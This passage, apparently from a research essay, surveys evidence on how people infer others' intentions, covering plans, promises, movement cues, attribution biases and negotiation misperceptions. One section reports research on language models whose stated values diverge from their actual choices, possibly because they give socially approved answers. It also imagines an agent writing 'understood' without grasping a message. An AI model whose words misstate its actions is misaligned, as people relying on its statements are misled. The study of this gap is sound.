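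Most studies compare people with each other, which creates a further problem for predicting one particular person. Jekauc and colleagues report that more than half of the variation in intentions and behaviour is within the same person over time, and a pattern found across people need not hold within any one of them. For example, colleagues who generally intend to answer messages quickly may well answer faster than colleagues who don't. But whether one of them answers quickly today depends mostly on how many meetings she has, so someone who works with her every day needs to know about her meetings to predict when she will reply.

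### Why people don't do what they intended

An intention can change before the time comes to act on it. Researchers measure an intention's stability by asking about it twice and comparing the answers. Sheeran and Webb conclude that stability is the best indicator of whether someone will carry out an intention, better than how certain the person claims to be. Many of the other factors that help people follow through, such as expecting to regret inaction, seem to work by making intentions more stable. This suggests that an observer would learn more from asking a partner about her plans again next week than from asking how sure she is today.

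Some people keep their intentions but can't act on them, perhaps because they lack money, skill, time or another person's cooperation. Sheeran and Webb report that people carry out intentions more often when the action is easier, but that their beliefs about how much control they have don't consistently make a difference. They suggest this may be because people generally overestimate how difficult things are. A partner's statement that a joint task will be hard may therefore be a poor guide to whether she will manage it.

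People sometimes fail to do what they intend because they forget. In a 2003 experiment by Gilles Einstein and colleagues, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of only five seconds. When they also had to divide their attention, 24% forgot. People can also remember an intention but miss a brief opportunity to act on it, or find that they never made the necessary preparations.

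Other goals can also compete with an intention, sometimes without the person noticing. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which activating the goal of moving fast made people less likely to carry out their intention to drive safely. Habit can weaken the link between intention and action too. Some experience with an activity makes intentions more stable and so better predictors of behaviour, but with a lot of experience people act automatically and their intentions predict less. A purchasing manager who has always accepted a supplier's first offer may do so again even after deciding to bargain harder.

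Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are based on what a person thinks of the action than when they are based on social pressure. A colleague who agrees to a plan in a meeting because everyone else has may sincerely intend to do her share, but she is less likely to do it than a colleague who likes the plan.

### If-then plans

People carry out their intentions more often when they decide in advance when and how they will act. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a situation to a response: "If the supplier asks for more than £50, I will end the call and ring my manager." Choosing the situation in advance makes it easier to notice, and linking it to a response makes that response more automatic, so the person doesn't have to deliberate under pressure.

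Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who made such plans did better than people who had only formed an intention (d = 0.65). By a standard conversion, if 50% of people without a plan acted, about 76% of people with one would. The benefit varies with the behaviour. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, cites a 2013 review of studies on physical activity that found a smaller effect for action planning (d = 0.31). That would raise 50% only to about 64%.

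Tracking progress also helps people do what they intend. In 138 experiments, interventions that got people to monitor their progress much more often (d = 1.98) improved their results (d = 0.40). According to *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, the effect was larger when people physically recorded the information and when they reported their results or made them public.

A partner who has an if-then plan is easier to predict because she is more likely to act, and because anyone who knows the plan knows when to expect her to act. So "When will you do it, and what will you do if the part is late?" is a better question than "Do you really intend to do it?", and answering the first question may also make her more likely to succeed.

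### Telling other people

Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, argued that announcing an intention can make people less likely to carry it out when it serves an identity goal, such as becoming a lawyer. Their explanation is that if other people notice a law student's intention to read law journals, she already feels a little more like a lawyer and has less need to read them. Many people assume that announcing an intention has the opposite effect, because they'd be embarrassed not to follow through.

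In the first of four experiments with students in Germany, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them or told the student that the page had been included by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had not been read reported acting on them on 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for those whose intentions had been read.

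The second experiment measured behaviour directly. Law students who intended to make the best of educational opportunities worked on legal cases for about 42 minutes if the experimenter had noticed that intention and 46 minutes if she hadn't. In the third, students who were strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists watched a recorded therapy session for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention to watch such recordings, and for 39 minutes if she hadn't. Weakly committed students watched for almost the same time either way. The fourth experiment tested the explanation with 24 law students. Those who had told a group their intentions felt more like lawyers afterwards.

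The third experiment is good evidence for the theory in that the effect appeared only where the theory predicted it. But the comparison among strongly committed students involved only about a dozen people, and the effect size (d = 2.96) is so large that chance probably inflated it. The four-minute difference in the second experiment is also only modest support for advising people to keep their plans secret.

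*Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, a blog post by Glessmer (2025), describes a search for follow-up work that found several related studies but no clear answer. One study found that medical and law students with strong but incomplete identity goals post many career symbols on Instagram. This fits the theory, but it doesn't test whether an audience makes people less likely to act on their intentions.

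Broader evidence suggests the opposite. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* combines 384 tests with 16,523 participants and finds that setting a goal had an average effect of 0.34 on behaviour. The effect was 0.41 larger when people set the goal publicly, but this compares different studies, so something else about the studies with public goals could explain it. Also, in most of the tests, someone else chose the participants' goals. The audience may matter too. *When goals are known* reports that people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status than they did.

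These findings are compatible if announcing an intention makes people more likely to follow through when the audience will judge the result, but less likely when the audience's attention is already the reward. A supplier who tells a customer when the goods will arrive is in the first situation, so Gollwitzer and colleagues' result is a weak reason to distrust announced delivery dates. It may be a better reason to be cautious about a manager who tells everyone he intends to become a more cooperative negotiator.

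### Promises and cooperation

Almost all of this evidence concerns health, study and other personal goals. Sincerity is a bigger question in cooperation, because someone may gain by breaking an agreement, while someone who skips the gym mostly harms herself. Cooperation also adds protections that exercise lacks, such as a contract or a partner who sends reminders. It isn't obvious whether these differences make the gap between intention and action larger or smaller. Many bargaining intentions, such as making a particular offer, also take only seconds to carry out, so the "about half" figure is more relevant to the weeks of work that follow a deal.

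In a field study by Baca-Motes and colleagues (2013), hotel guests who were asked to commit to reusing their towels were particularly likely to do so when they made a specific pledge and wore a pin to show it. Kessler (2017) found in a field study of more than 250 workplaces that visible signs of commitment increased donations to charity. But Koessler and colleagues (2019) found that people who voluntarily promised to pay their taxes on time had been more likely to pay on time even before they promised.

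Koessler and colleagues' finding is a problem for a tax office that hopes promises will make people pay, but much less of one for an observer who only wants to predict who will pay, because people who promise voluntarily are still the more reliable ones. If the office made everyone promise, the observer could no longer use promises to tell who is more reliable. There is also little evidence that written contracts help people meet their own goals. In 21 tests covered by *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, combining a goal with a witnessed contract had an effect of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with only 791 participants. Experiments with money at stake test more directly whether people keep their word when they could earn more by breaking it.

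### What language models say and what they choose

Tests of language models borrow a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu et al., 2025) compares the principles a model expresses when asked general questions with the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios. For example, a tester might ask a model whether honesty matters more than saving money, then give it a negotiation in which a small lie would save £200.

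Stated intentions and actions often differ. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes the divergence that Gu and colleagues found as substantial. It also cites work by Shen and colleagues on mismatches between models' stated values and their actions, and a finding by Rozen and colleagues that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines this elicitation problem for the gap between what models say they prefer and what their choices reveal, and notes that researchers have been moving from survey questions to watching what models choose in detailed scenarios.

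A mismatch rate from such a test can't be compared with the "about half" for people, because endorsing a principle is not the same as intending a particular action. Someone who values her health but never meant to go running hasn't failed to carry out an intention. The scenario may also only ask the model what it would choose, without having it act. And unless the tester includes the first answer in the second prompt, or the system stores it, the model chooses with no record of what it said.

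A test closer to the human studies would be to ask an agent what it will do in a specific task, then have it do the task while it can still see its answer. The buying agent that planned to settle near £45 and then paid £52 would count as a mismatch, but that wouldn't show whether its written plan had any influence on its actions.

### Failed intentions or no stable intention

Suppose 70% of a model's answers to differently worded versions of a question state that it would honour an agreed delivery date, and it honours the date in 70% of simulated deals. If its answers and actions all vary independently, an answer and an action will disagree 42% of the time, and so will two answers. The mismatch between answers and actions could therefore be mistaken for a large intention-behaviour gap when the model may have no settled intention for its actions to depart from.

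Another model states in 95% of its answers that it would honour the date, but it does so only 55% of the time. Its answers and actions disagree about 46% of the time, nearly the same rate as before, but its answers are consistent, disagreeing with each other less than 10% of the time. Even so, the mismatch may not be a failure to carry out an intention. Gu and colleagues point out that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable responses as well as intentions, so the model may have learned to give the answer people approve of.

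Researchers who report a mismatch between stated intentions and actions should also report how often the stated intentions are inconsistent with each other, and how often the actions are. Human studies support this less strongly, finding that the stability of an intention best predicts whether someone will act on it.

Economists can check whether choices are consistent without asking people about their preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices fits some fixed preference of a standard kind exactly when it satisfies a condition known as GARP, which rules out certain cycles. Suppose a buyer can afford either of two contracts with money to spare on both Monday and Tuesday, though prices differ between the days. If she chooses the contract with faster delivery on Monday and the slower one on Tuesday, no single fixed preference of that kind explains both choices.

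*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results from such tests on language models vary with the prompt, model, version and subject. It also warns that the theory assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets, while these tests treat the prompt as something like a budget. If a new prompt changes the model's preferences as well as its options, inconsistent choices may be more like those of two people with different preferences than those of one irrational person.

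On this evidence, unstable answers probably explain a good deal of the mismatch between what language models say they intend and what they do, though how much is unclear. A firm that negotiates with a model can detect unstable answers by asking the same question in several ways. But if the answers are stable and still don't match the model's actions, asking again will only make the firm more confident in a wrong prediction, so it needs a record of what the model has done in similar deals.

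### Predicting actions from known intentions

Even someone who could read intentions perfectly would often be wrong about actions. In the table of 100 people, someone who knew each person's intention and predicted that they would follow it would be right 74 times. Predicting that nobody would act, knowing only that 30 people in 100 do, would be right 70 times. Predictions based on intentions are right for 94% of the people who don't intend to act, but only 54% of those who do.

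Inferring bad faith from a broken promise is also risky. Suppose 100 suppliers promise early delivery and 90 of them mean it. If half of the sincere suppliers deliver early and none of the insincere ones do, 55 suppliers break their promise, and 45 of those meant to keep it. A customer who treats every broken promise as a sign of bad faith will be wrong about four times in five. Suppliers may well be more reliable than people who plan to exercise, but even if nine in ten of the sincere ones delivered early, 9 of the 19 broken promises would come from sincere suppliers.

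## Laboratory tests in which the true intention is known

Researchers need to know an actor's true intention to measure how often observers identify it correctly, but in many studies they don't. Baker and colleagues, for example, compared their formula's results with people's beliefs about a dot that had no intentions. Other researchers treat whatever the actor did next as the intention.

### Scoring by outcome

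When two people reach for the last apple in a bowl, both intend to take it, but a researcher who labels the recording by who got the apple will count only one intention. Hung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild*, call this the "intention by outcome" problem and argue that it is common in research on intention estimation. Developers look ahead in each recording to see what happened, then train the system to predict it from the earlier part. The system may forecast outcomes well, but it learns to treat people who failed as if they had never tried.

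In the earlier table of 100 people, scoring by outcome would miss the 23 who intended to act but didn't, and would wrongly count the 3 who acted without intending to. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Hung and colleagues cite findings that women participate less in conversations. A system scored by outcome would classify them as not wanting to speak, even if other people kept talking over them.

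To test whether such unfulfilled intentions are detectable, the researchers used ten minutes of recordings from a professional networking event, with 13 people who wore microphones and motion sensors and were visible on camera. One researcher marked each moment when someone probably wanted to speak but didn't, going by signs such as leaning in, clearing the throat or audibly opening the mouth. In 22 of the 39 marked moments, the person seemed to want to start speaking, and in the other 17, to continue.

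The researchers then trained a program on people's movements just before they spoke. Given one or two seconds of movement, the program detected unfulfilled intentions about as well as fulfilled ones, and it did best on people who wanted to start speaking. Wanting to speak may therefore look similar whether or not the person gets a chance. But nobody asked the 13 people what they had wanted, so the program's score measures only how well it matched one observer's impression.

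Asking people what they intend during a conversation would disturb it, and people asked afterwards may reinterpret what they were doing. Laboratory researchers avoid both problems by giving the actor an intention in advance. The instruction is a good ground truth for a simple task, because a volunteer told to pick up a cup has little reason to do anything else. It would work poorly for studying generosity, since a person told to act generously may not feel generous.

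### A knot over a dot

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) reports the most striking failure to infer an intention. Viewers watched a 32-second video of a demonstrator and a volunteer at a whiteboard, each holding a pen inside one loop of a rubber band shaped like a figure of eight, with a knot in the middle. The volunteer had a private instruction to keep the knot over a dot on the board while the demonstrator moved his pen about. The viewers had to say what the instruction was.

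In Study 1, none of about 100 visitors to university open days named the goal. Many thought the volunteer had to draw something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the task was to copy the demonstrator, do the opposite of what he did or stop him from drawing. In Study 2, an online survey whose instructions mentioned the knot, 26 of 203 first-time viewers (13%) named the goal.

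Study 3 tested whether people missed the goal because they were looking in the wrong place. Of 40 people told to watch the knot, 5 named the goal, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen. However, those told to watch the knot reported looking at the pen nearly as much as at the knot. With only nine correct answers, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The results are good evidence that telling people where to look doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that attention makes no difference.

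Most viewers in the first two studies found the right answer believable once they heard it (68% of the first-time viewers in Study 2). This suggests that recognising the goal is easier than thinking of it. But nobody offered them a plausible false answer for comparison, so some may just have been agreeing with the experimenter.

A little algebra explains why side effects looked like goals. Write k for the knot's position relative to the dot along one axis, v for the position of the volunteer's pen and d for the position of the demonstrator's. Both pens pull on the knot, so in Willett and colleagues' model

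k = v + d

To keep k at 0, the volunteer must keep v equal to −d. Whenever the demonstrator's pen moves, the volunteer's pen must move equally far in the opposite direction, so it draws a mirror image of his line. The volunteer doesn't choose the shape of this image and doesn't need to notice it. Viewers see a moving pen and a growing picture, but the knot hardly moves if the volunteer is doing well. In general, the better someone is at keeping something constant, the less reason observers have to notice it.

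Willett and colleagues also built a computer model whose only goal was to control the knot. At each step it changed the pen's position by the rule

v ← v + s × (g × (r − k) − v)

where r is the position in which the model tries to keep the knot, g sets how strongly it reacts to an error and s sets how quickly the pen moves. After they had fitted these values to the video, the model needed only the demonstrator's movements to reproduce the volunteer's. Its pen positions correlated 0.98 with the real ones and were typically off by about 3% of the full range. The model drew the kangaroos without any goal of drawing.

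This shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the picture. It doesn't show that the volunteer had no other goal, because someone who set out to mirror the demonstrator's pen would have drawn almost the same line. Viewers who answered "do the opposite" were wrong about the instruction, but their answer fit the pen movements. To tell the two goals apart by behaviour alone, someone could push the knot aside with a finger. Only a volunteer who cared about the knot would pull it back.

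The scores of 0% and 13% are very weak evidence of how often people misread each other in ordinary life. All three of Willett and colleagues' studies used the same video, and one could object that the task was built to mislead. Willett and colleagues reply that two earlier studies also found that most people misidentified an actor's intention, even when they could choose from a list. But those studies used tracking movements too, so they don't show how common the mistake is in other kinds of task.

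The mistake probably happens elsewhere too, because people often try to keep something constant. For example, a buyer who only wants to keep her spending on parts at £10,000 a month will order fewer when the price rises and more when it falls. Her supplier may think she is punishing him for raising his prices. He could easily make the same mistake about an AI agent with a fixed budget.

### Telling what a hand will do next

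People are somewhat better at judging what a hand is about to do. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to pour from it or to drink from it. A statistical method that classified each movement using features such as wrist height identified the intention correctly 92.3% of the time, so the movements clearly differed.

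Other participants then watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. For the 100 most typical movements, they scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that an observer would rate a random pouring movement as more likely to be pouring than a random drinking movement. A second group saw 256 movements, typical or not, and was right 51.9% of the time, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

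Cavallo and colleagues then worked out which features observers relied on. A low wrist, for example, made them more likely to expect pouring. When the researchers picked movements in which these features indicated the true intention, a third group of observers was right 67.7% of the time. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports slightly higher accuracy for the same two intentions, at 74% for drinking and 73% for pouring. *Doing It Your Way* finds that some people's style of movement is harder to read than others'.

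The difference between 92% and 52% is mostly a behaviour-perception gap, meaning that the movements contained the information but the observers didn't use it. A robot with good sensors might therefore learn to anticipate a grasp better than a human colleague can, at least when there are only two possibilities. The robot's own movements might also be easier for people to read if its designers exaggerated the few features that observers notice.

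Even this limited skill may not extend outside the laboratory. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors picking up cups either to drink or to put them somewhere else. The camera showed the actor's upper body, roughly as someone across a dinner table would see it. In a first experiment with 30 people, the median score was 50.8%. After each guess, these participants saw what the actor did, but they showed no sign of improving over 64 videos. In a larger online experiment, participants averaged 46.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

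Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the movements, so their observers may have missed the relevant differences, or there may have been too few differences to see. The actors also wore hats that hid their eyes. This was necessary to test movement alone, but people at a real dinner table could see where the actor was looking.

Studies disagree about which viewpoint is best for recognising intentions. According to Rutkowska and colleagues, a 2013 study by Naish and others found that people did best from the front and worst from above, although they couldn't reliably predict the next action. *The role of perspective in discriminating between social and non-social intentions* (Ciardo, Campanini and colleagues, 2017) found that, for fast movements, participants could recognise a social intention from the side but did worse from the front, which is how people usually see someone they are negotiating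 with.

### When observers rely on expectations

Outside such experiments, observers usually have some idea of what a person is likely to do before the movement starts. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) tested how much these expectations matter when the movement is hard to read. In each of its four experiments, 30 people watched videos of hands moving small objects and predicted how the last movement would end.

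In two of the experiments, one actor either made a single movement or built a shape in three moves. In the other two, a second player could cooperate with the first or refuse, either through a single movement or through the final arrangement of the objects. The researchers created expectations by showing clear videos in which some intentions were more common than others. In the two-player experiments, participants learned to expect the second player to play "tit for tat", returning cooperation for cooperation and refusal for refusal. Between these videos, the researchers showed test clips that stopped earlier and in which the expected intention was no more common than the others.

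| What participants had to infer | Shortest clips, correct when expected / unexpected | Longest test clips, correct when expected / unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| One person's single movement | 57% / 38% | 96% / 91% |
| The shape one person was building | 65% / 41% | 99% / 93% |
| Cooperation or refusal, by a single movement | 65% / 42% | 96% / 87% |
| Cooperation or refusal, by the final arrangement | 64% / 36% | 97% / 80% |

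Expectations mattered most when there was little to see, as the formula for combining a prior with evidence implies. They influenced judgements about larger goals more than judgements about single movements, and judgements about cooperation more than judgements about one person acting alone. Chambon and colleagues suggest that this is because the same movement is compatible with more intentions when people are judging larger goals or cooperation. The sizes of the differences can be compared only roughly, because each experiment used different people and the games had two possible answers, while the other experiments had three.

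The 36% accuracy in the last experiment is worse than tossing a coin. Knowing a player's reputation made participants better at reading players who acted in character and worse at reading those who didn't, so their overall accuracy barely changed. On the longest test clips, the average accuracy across the expected and unexpected cases was about 88% before participants learned the reputation and 89% afterwards.

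Reputations are usually more informative than they were in these test clips, so it makes sense to rely on them. But this makes it harder for anyone who changes to be believed. If a supplier known for hard bargaining sincerely offers to share some savings, the buyer is likely to look for a catch, and an ambiguous offer will probably not reassure her.

### Mistaking orders and accidents for intentions

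Observers also misjudge whether an action reflects the actor's own wishes. One such error is correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute to character what the situation explains. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a classic 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris. Students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judged what the writers really believed. Even when told that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side, students tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay was more favourable to Castro than the writer of an anti-Castro one, though the difference was smaller than when the writer had chosen freely.

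The experiment didn't need a record of each writer's real opinion. If a coach assigns the sides, the side a student defends is no evidence of what the student thinks, so readers should have given the two groups of writers the same ratings on average. Later experiments ruled out some simple explanations, such as readers misunderstanding the instructions.

Gilbert and Malone argue that the bias has several causes. Some observers don't know about the pressure on the actor, and telling them may be enough to prevent the bias. Others know about the pressure but don't allow for it enough. For example, a supplier who finds a buying agent stubborn may not know that its firm has forbidden it to pay more than £50 a unit. Even after he finds out, he may still think it is stubborn.

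Intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that people do things on purpose. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, found that people were more likely to interpret an ambiguous sentence, such as "He set the house on fire", as describing a deliberate act when they had to answer quickly. She concluded that people assume intention by default and need further thought to recognise an accident. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) found no such effect of time pressure. Neither result shows how often people are wrong, because the sentences don't specify whether the act was deliberate.

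Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, showed participants videos of a finger pressing a key and asked whether the person had pressed it or a mechanism had pulled the finger down. Every video showed the same movement, which the mechanism had caused, but participants judged it intentional 62.5% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 42 people and 61% of the time in an online experiment with 323.

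The instructions had led participants to expect both kinds of movement, so those who couldn't tell them apart might have answered "intentional" about half the time anyway. The extra 11 to 12.5 percentage points are therefore a better measure of the bias than the full error rate. Having to remember a string of digits didn't significantly increase the bias, which is some evidence against Rosset's view that recognising an accident takes more mental effort.

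Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that people judged simple, concrete actions to be intentional regardless of what they knew about the actor's state of mind. Clicking a button is such an action, so others will probably think that someone who clicks "reject" by mistake in an online negotiation meant to do it.

### Which intentions need context

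Movement alone can help an observer guess the next step of a simple action if there are few possibilities and the actor moves in a typical way. Even then, observers are right perhaps 60% to 75% of the time when chance is 50%. To infer the actor's larger purpose, they need information that the movement doesn't show.

The information observers need depends on the intention. To recognise that someone is keeping something constant, an observer has to know what would have changed if the person had done nothing. To recognise cooperation, he has to know what the other person did first and what refusing to cooperate would have looked like. To judge whether an offer is generous, he has to know what else the bidder could have offered and whether anyone had set her a limit.

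People who negotiate with an AI agent in writing have no movements to watch, so they can infer its intentions only from its words, its offers and what they know about its situation, which may be very little. The agent could probably help by stating its limits and what it is responding to, though people would still need some reason to believe it.

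## Paired reports from negotiations, conversations and joint projects

Researchers who study negotiations and conversations often ask people about their intentions, because an experimenter can't instruct a negotiator to want a fair deal. In a paired-report study, one side says what they meant or how they think they came across, the other side says what they perceived, and the researcher compares the answers.

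After the failed boat sale, for instance, a researcher could ask the neighbour what he intended and what he thinks the seller made of his offer, then ask the seller what he thought the neighbour was up to. She could also play a recording to outsiders. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Compare | With | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| What the actor meant | What the observer thinks the actor meant | The two gaps combined |
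| How the actor expects to have come across | How the observer saw the actor | How little the actor knows about the impression they made |
| What the observer perceived | What outsiders perceive in a recording | Whether someone else would have read the behaviour differently |

An actor can do badly on one of these comparisons and well on another. If the neighbour meant to be kind but knew he had sounded greedy, he could ring that evening to explain. If he instead thought the seller had recognised his generosity, he would probably blame the refusal on bad manners.

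### The tapping study

Newton's dissertation showed that actors overestimate how much they convey. She had people choose a popular tune, tap it with a finger and estimate how likely a listener was to identify it. The tappers were substantially overconfident. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, a secondhand account, they picked from a list of 25 well-known songs, and listeners identified only three of the 120 tunes (2.5%). The count may be inexact because it comes from a retelling, but the conclusion would be much the same if listeners had identified six.

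Newton's explanation is that people don't recognise how little of what they have in mind comes through in their behaviour. A tapper presumably hears the melody in her head while she taps, but the listener hears only knocks, which have a rhythm but no pitch. He lacks most of the information that would identify the tune, so paying closer attention would help him little. The tapper may also have tapped perfectly and been wrong only in her estimate.

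Tapping is an extreme case, since negotiators can use words, but speakers can still fail to notice when ambiguous words are misunderstood. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes an experiment by the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly with 40 pairs of speakers and listeners. The speakers knew that what they were saying was ambiguous, yet nearly half the time when they thought the listener had understood them, the listener hadn't.

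This figure is more useful than the overall error rate for preventing misunderstandings, because a speaker who suspects a misunderstanding can try again, but one who thinks the listener understood has no reason to. If a supplier believed that a customer had understood 80 of his messages, and the same rate applied, the customer would have misunderstood nearly 40 of them without the supplier realising. Business messages are usually less ambiguous than the material in the experiment, so the real number should be lower.

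### How visible a negotiator's goals are

In *The illusion of transparency in negotiations*, Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who tried to conceal their preferences overestimated how much they had revealed. Experienced negotiators who tried to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners could discern them.

One possible explanation is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. Someone who knows the answer to a riddle tends to think the riddle is easy, whoever wrote it. The illusion of transparency, by contrast, concerns one's own thoughts and feelings. In a further study, Van Boven and colleagues showed that the curse of knowledge was not the whole explanation.

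The same illusion can lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose a buyer is trying to hide that she needs parts by Friday. She may feel that the supplier has noticed, and offer him a premium he would not have thought to ask for. Another buyer wants the supplier to know that she cares more about delivery than price. She mentions it once, thinks she has made it clear, and then wonders why he keeps offering discounts.

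If she thinks her priorities are obvious, she may also take the supplier's discounts as a refusal to listen, when he may simply have missed her remark. An actor who overestimates how visible her own goals are can therefore misjudge the other side's goals when she is the observer.

Even when a negotiator states her goals, her counterpart may not believe her. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) proposes that when one side's gain is the other's loss, negotiators expect less honesty than there is, because they think differently when deciding whether to be honest than when deciding whether to believe their counterpart is honest. If so, a truthful buyer is likely to think that saying something once is enough, while the supplier is likely to suspect that it is a tactic.

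An AI agent that bargains for a firm could avoid part of this problem by repeating its main priorities and checking whether the other side's offers reflect them.

### Pushing too hard, or thinking so

A negotiator may also misjudge how forceful she seemed. Daniel Ames and Abbie Wazlawek examined this in four studies, three with MBA students on negotiation courses and one an online survey of 500 American adults. According to Columbia Business School's announcement of the work, pairs of students held mock negotiations over issues such as licensing rights. Each student then answered questions about their own assertiveness and their counterpart's, and guessed what the counterpart had said about them.

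In one of the studies, 56% of the people whose counterparts found them over-assertive thought they had come across as appropriately assertive or under-assertive. Similarly, 57% of those whose counterparts found them under-assertive thought they had come across as appropriately assertive or over-assertive.

There were three possible answers (too little, about right and too much), so someone who picked one at random would be right a third of the time. By that standard, 44% is slightly better than guessing, although the announcement compares these results to a coin flip. Whether it reflects any insight depends on how many other people gave the same answer. If 44% of the people who had seemed reasonable also thought they had pushed too hard, the belief would not indicate how someone had come across.

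Ames and Wazlawek found that many people whose counterparts thought they were appropriately assertive believed they had been too assertive, which they call the line-crossing illusion. As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose that counterparts find 30 of 100 negotiators over-assertive, 40 about right and 30 under-assertive. Of the 30 who seemed over-assertive, 13 know it, which is close to the rate in the study. If 12 of the 40 who seemed about right and 3 of the 30 who seemed under-assertive also think they went too far, then 28 people think so and 15 of them are wrong.

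People with the illusion were more likely to try to repair the relationship, sometimes by agreeing to a less valuable deal in a later negotiation. Both sides often missed out on a better deal as a result. Although one side's concession is usually the other's gain, both can lose when a deal has several parts, because people find good trades by holding out on what matters to them. If a buyer gives way on everything to make peace, the two sides may never discover that she would have paid well for faster delivery, which would have cost the supplier almost nothing.

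She would lose less by first finding out whether the supplier minded. He might be too polite to admit it, and politeness may be part of why negotiators misjudge the impressions they make. A negotiator has to judge how she came across from her counterpart's reactions, and people who resent a tough opponent often smile and shake hands anyway. If he does this, her mistake about the impression she made is partly a misreading of someone who is hiding what he thinks.

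The counterpart's rating records how a negotiator came across, so it is a good ground truth for that impression. It is a poor one for whether she pushed too hard, because a seller who hates haggling might call anyone who asks for a discount aggressive.

### Listening

People in conversation also have to judge whether the other person is paying attention. Collins, Minson and colleagues (2023), in *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation*, tested this in five studies with 1,225 participants. People's minds wandered 24% of the time. In some of the studies, the researchers used instructions and incentives to make people listen attentively, listen inattentively or divide their attention, which was a better way to know how attentive listeners were than asking them afterwards.

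Listeners could change how attentively they listened, but speakers struggled to notice and often believed their partners were listening when they weren't. Speakers consistently overestimated their partners' attention, even when the partners couldn't hear their words but had an incentive to act as if they could.

Outside observers also overestimated how attentive listeners were, even though they, unlike speakers, didn't have to work out what to say next. Listeners who looked back on their own listening overestimated it too. Collins and colleagues conclude that this is at least partly because attentive and inattentive listeners behave in largely indistinguishable ways. Training observers might help when movements contain information that people don't use, as in the experiment on pouring and drinking, but listeners' behaviour may contain little information about attention for observers to learn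 to use.

Assuming that people are listening is also a fairly good rule. If minds wander 24% of the time, a speaker who always assumes attention is right 76% of the time. But in a negotiation, a counterpart may nod at the sentence containing the delivery date without taking it in. The speaker can learn more by asking the counterpart to repeat the date than by watching their face. The same applies to an AI agent, which could write "understood" whether or not it had processed the message correctly.

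### Conversations with the wrong person

In listening studies, the listener knows that his mind has wandered. People can also miss a breakdown in communication when they are trying to follow the conversation. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students who were strangers chatted by instant message about a cartoon of five famous people. In the first study, the two saw the same cartoon in different colours and had to find the differences. In the second, they discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with.

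Meanwhile, another pair chatted about a cartoon with different people in it. Four times during the 15-minute chat, the software swapped partners between the two pairs for 30 seconds without telling anyone. A student might then receive a remark about somebody who wasn't in her cartoon. At the end, the researchers told her they might have put her in a group with crossed messages, asked which group she thought she was in, and offered her $3 for the right answer.

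Before the studies, the researchers had described such a situation to 20 students and professors, and all 20 thought people would notice. In the first study, 11 of 19 participants said someone had crossed their conversation, and in the second, 10 of 15 did. These counts leave out six people whose answer contradicted everything else they had reported about the chat. When the researchers also excluded people who might not have seen a clear sign of a crossing, the figures were 10 of 15 and 8 of 11. Between 27% and 42% of participants therefore missed the crossings, depending on the study and the analysis.

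These numbers may overstate how many participants noticed the crossings. The researchers ran both tasks again without crossings, with 10 new people in each, and 6 of the 20 said that their messages had been crossed. Psychology students may well suspect a trick even when there is none. Counting everyone in the two main studies, including the six people with contradictory answers, 26 of 40 said that there had been crossings. If the same share, 30%, of those who noticed nothing still reported crossings, only about half of the participants really noticed them. This estimate is rough because the groups were so small.

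Four outside judges who read the transcripts were much better than the participants at telling crossed conversations from normal ones. They misclassified only 1 of 20 crossed transcripts in the first study and 4 of 20 in the second. This suggests that the evidence was usually visible on the screen and that the participants who missed the crossing failed to recognise it. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because the judges knew that some conversations had been crossed and could take as long as they liked, while the participants had no reason to suspect it and had a task to finish.

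Galantucci and Roberts suggest that ordinary conversational skill may be partly responsible. Listeners expect remarks to be relevant, so when one seems irrelevant, they look for an interpretation that makes it fit. This usually helps, since people often express themselves badly. But it can also lead a listener to attribute an intention to their partner when the message came from someone else with a different purpose. An AI agent that handles many negotiations at once could send a message to the wrong customer, and the customer might invent a sensible reason for it instead of pointing out the mistake.

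### Facts that look like opinions

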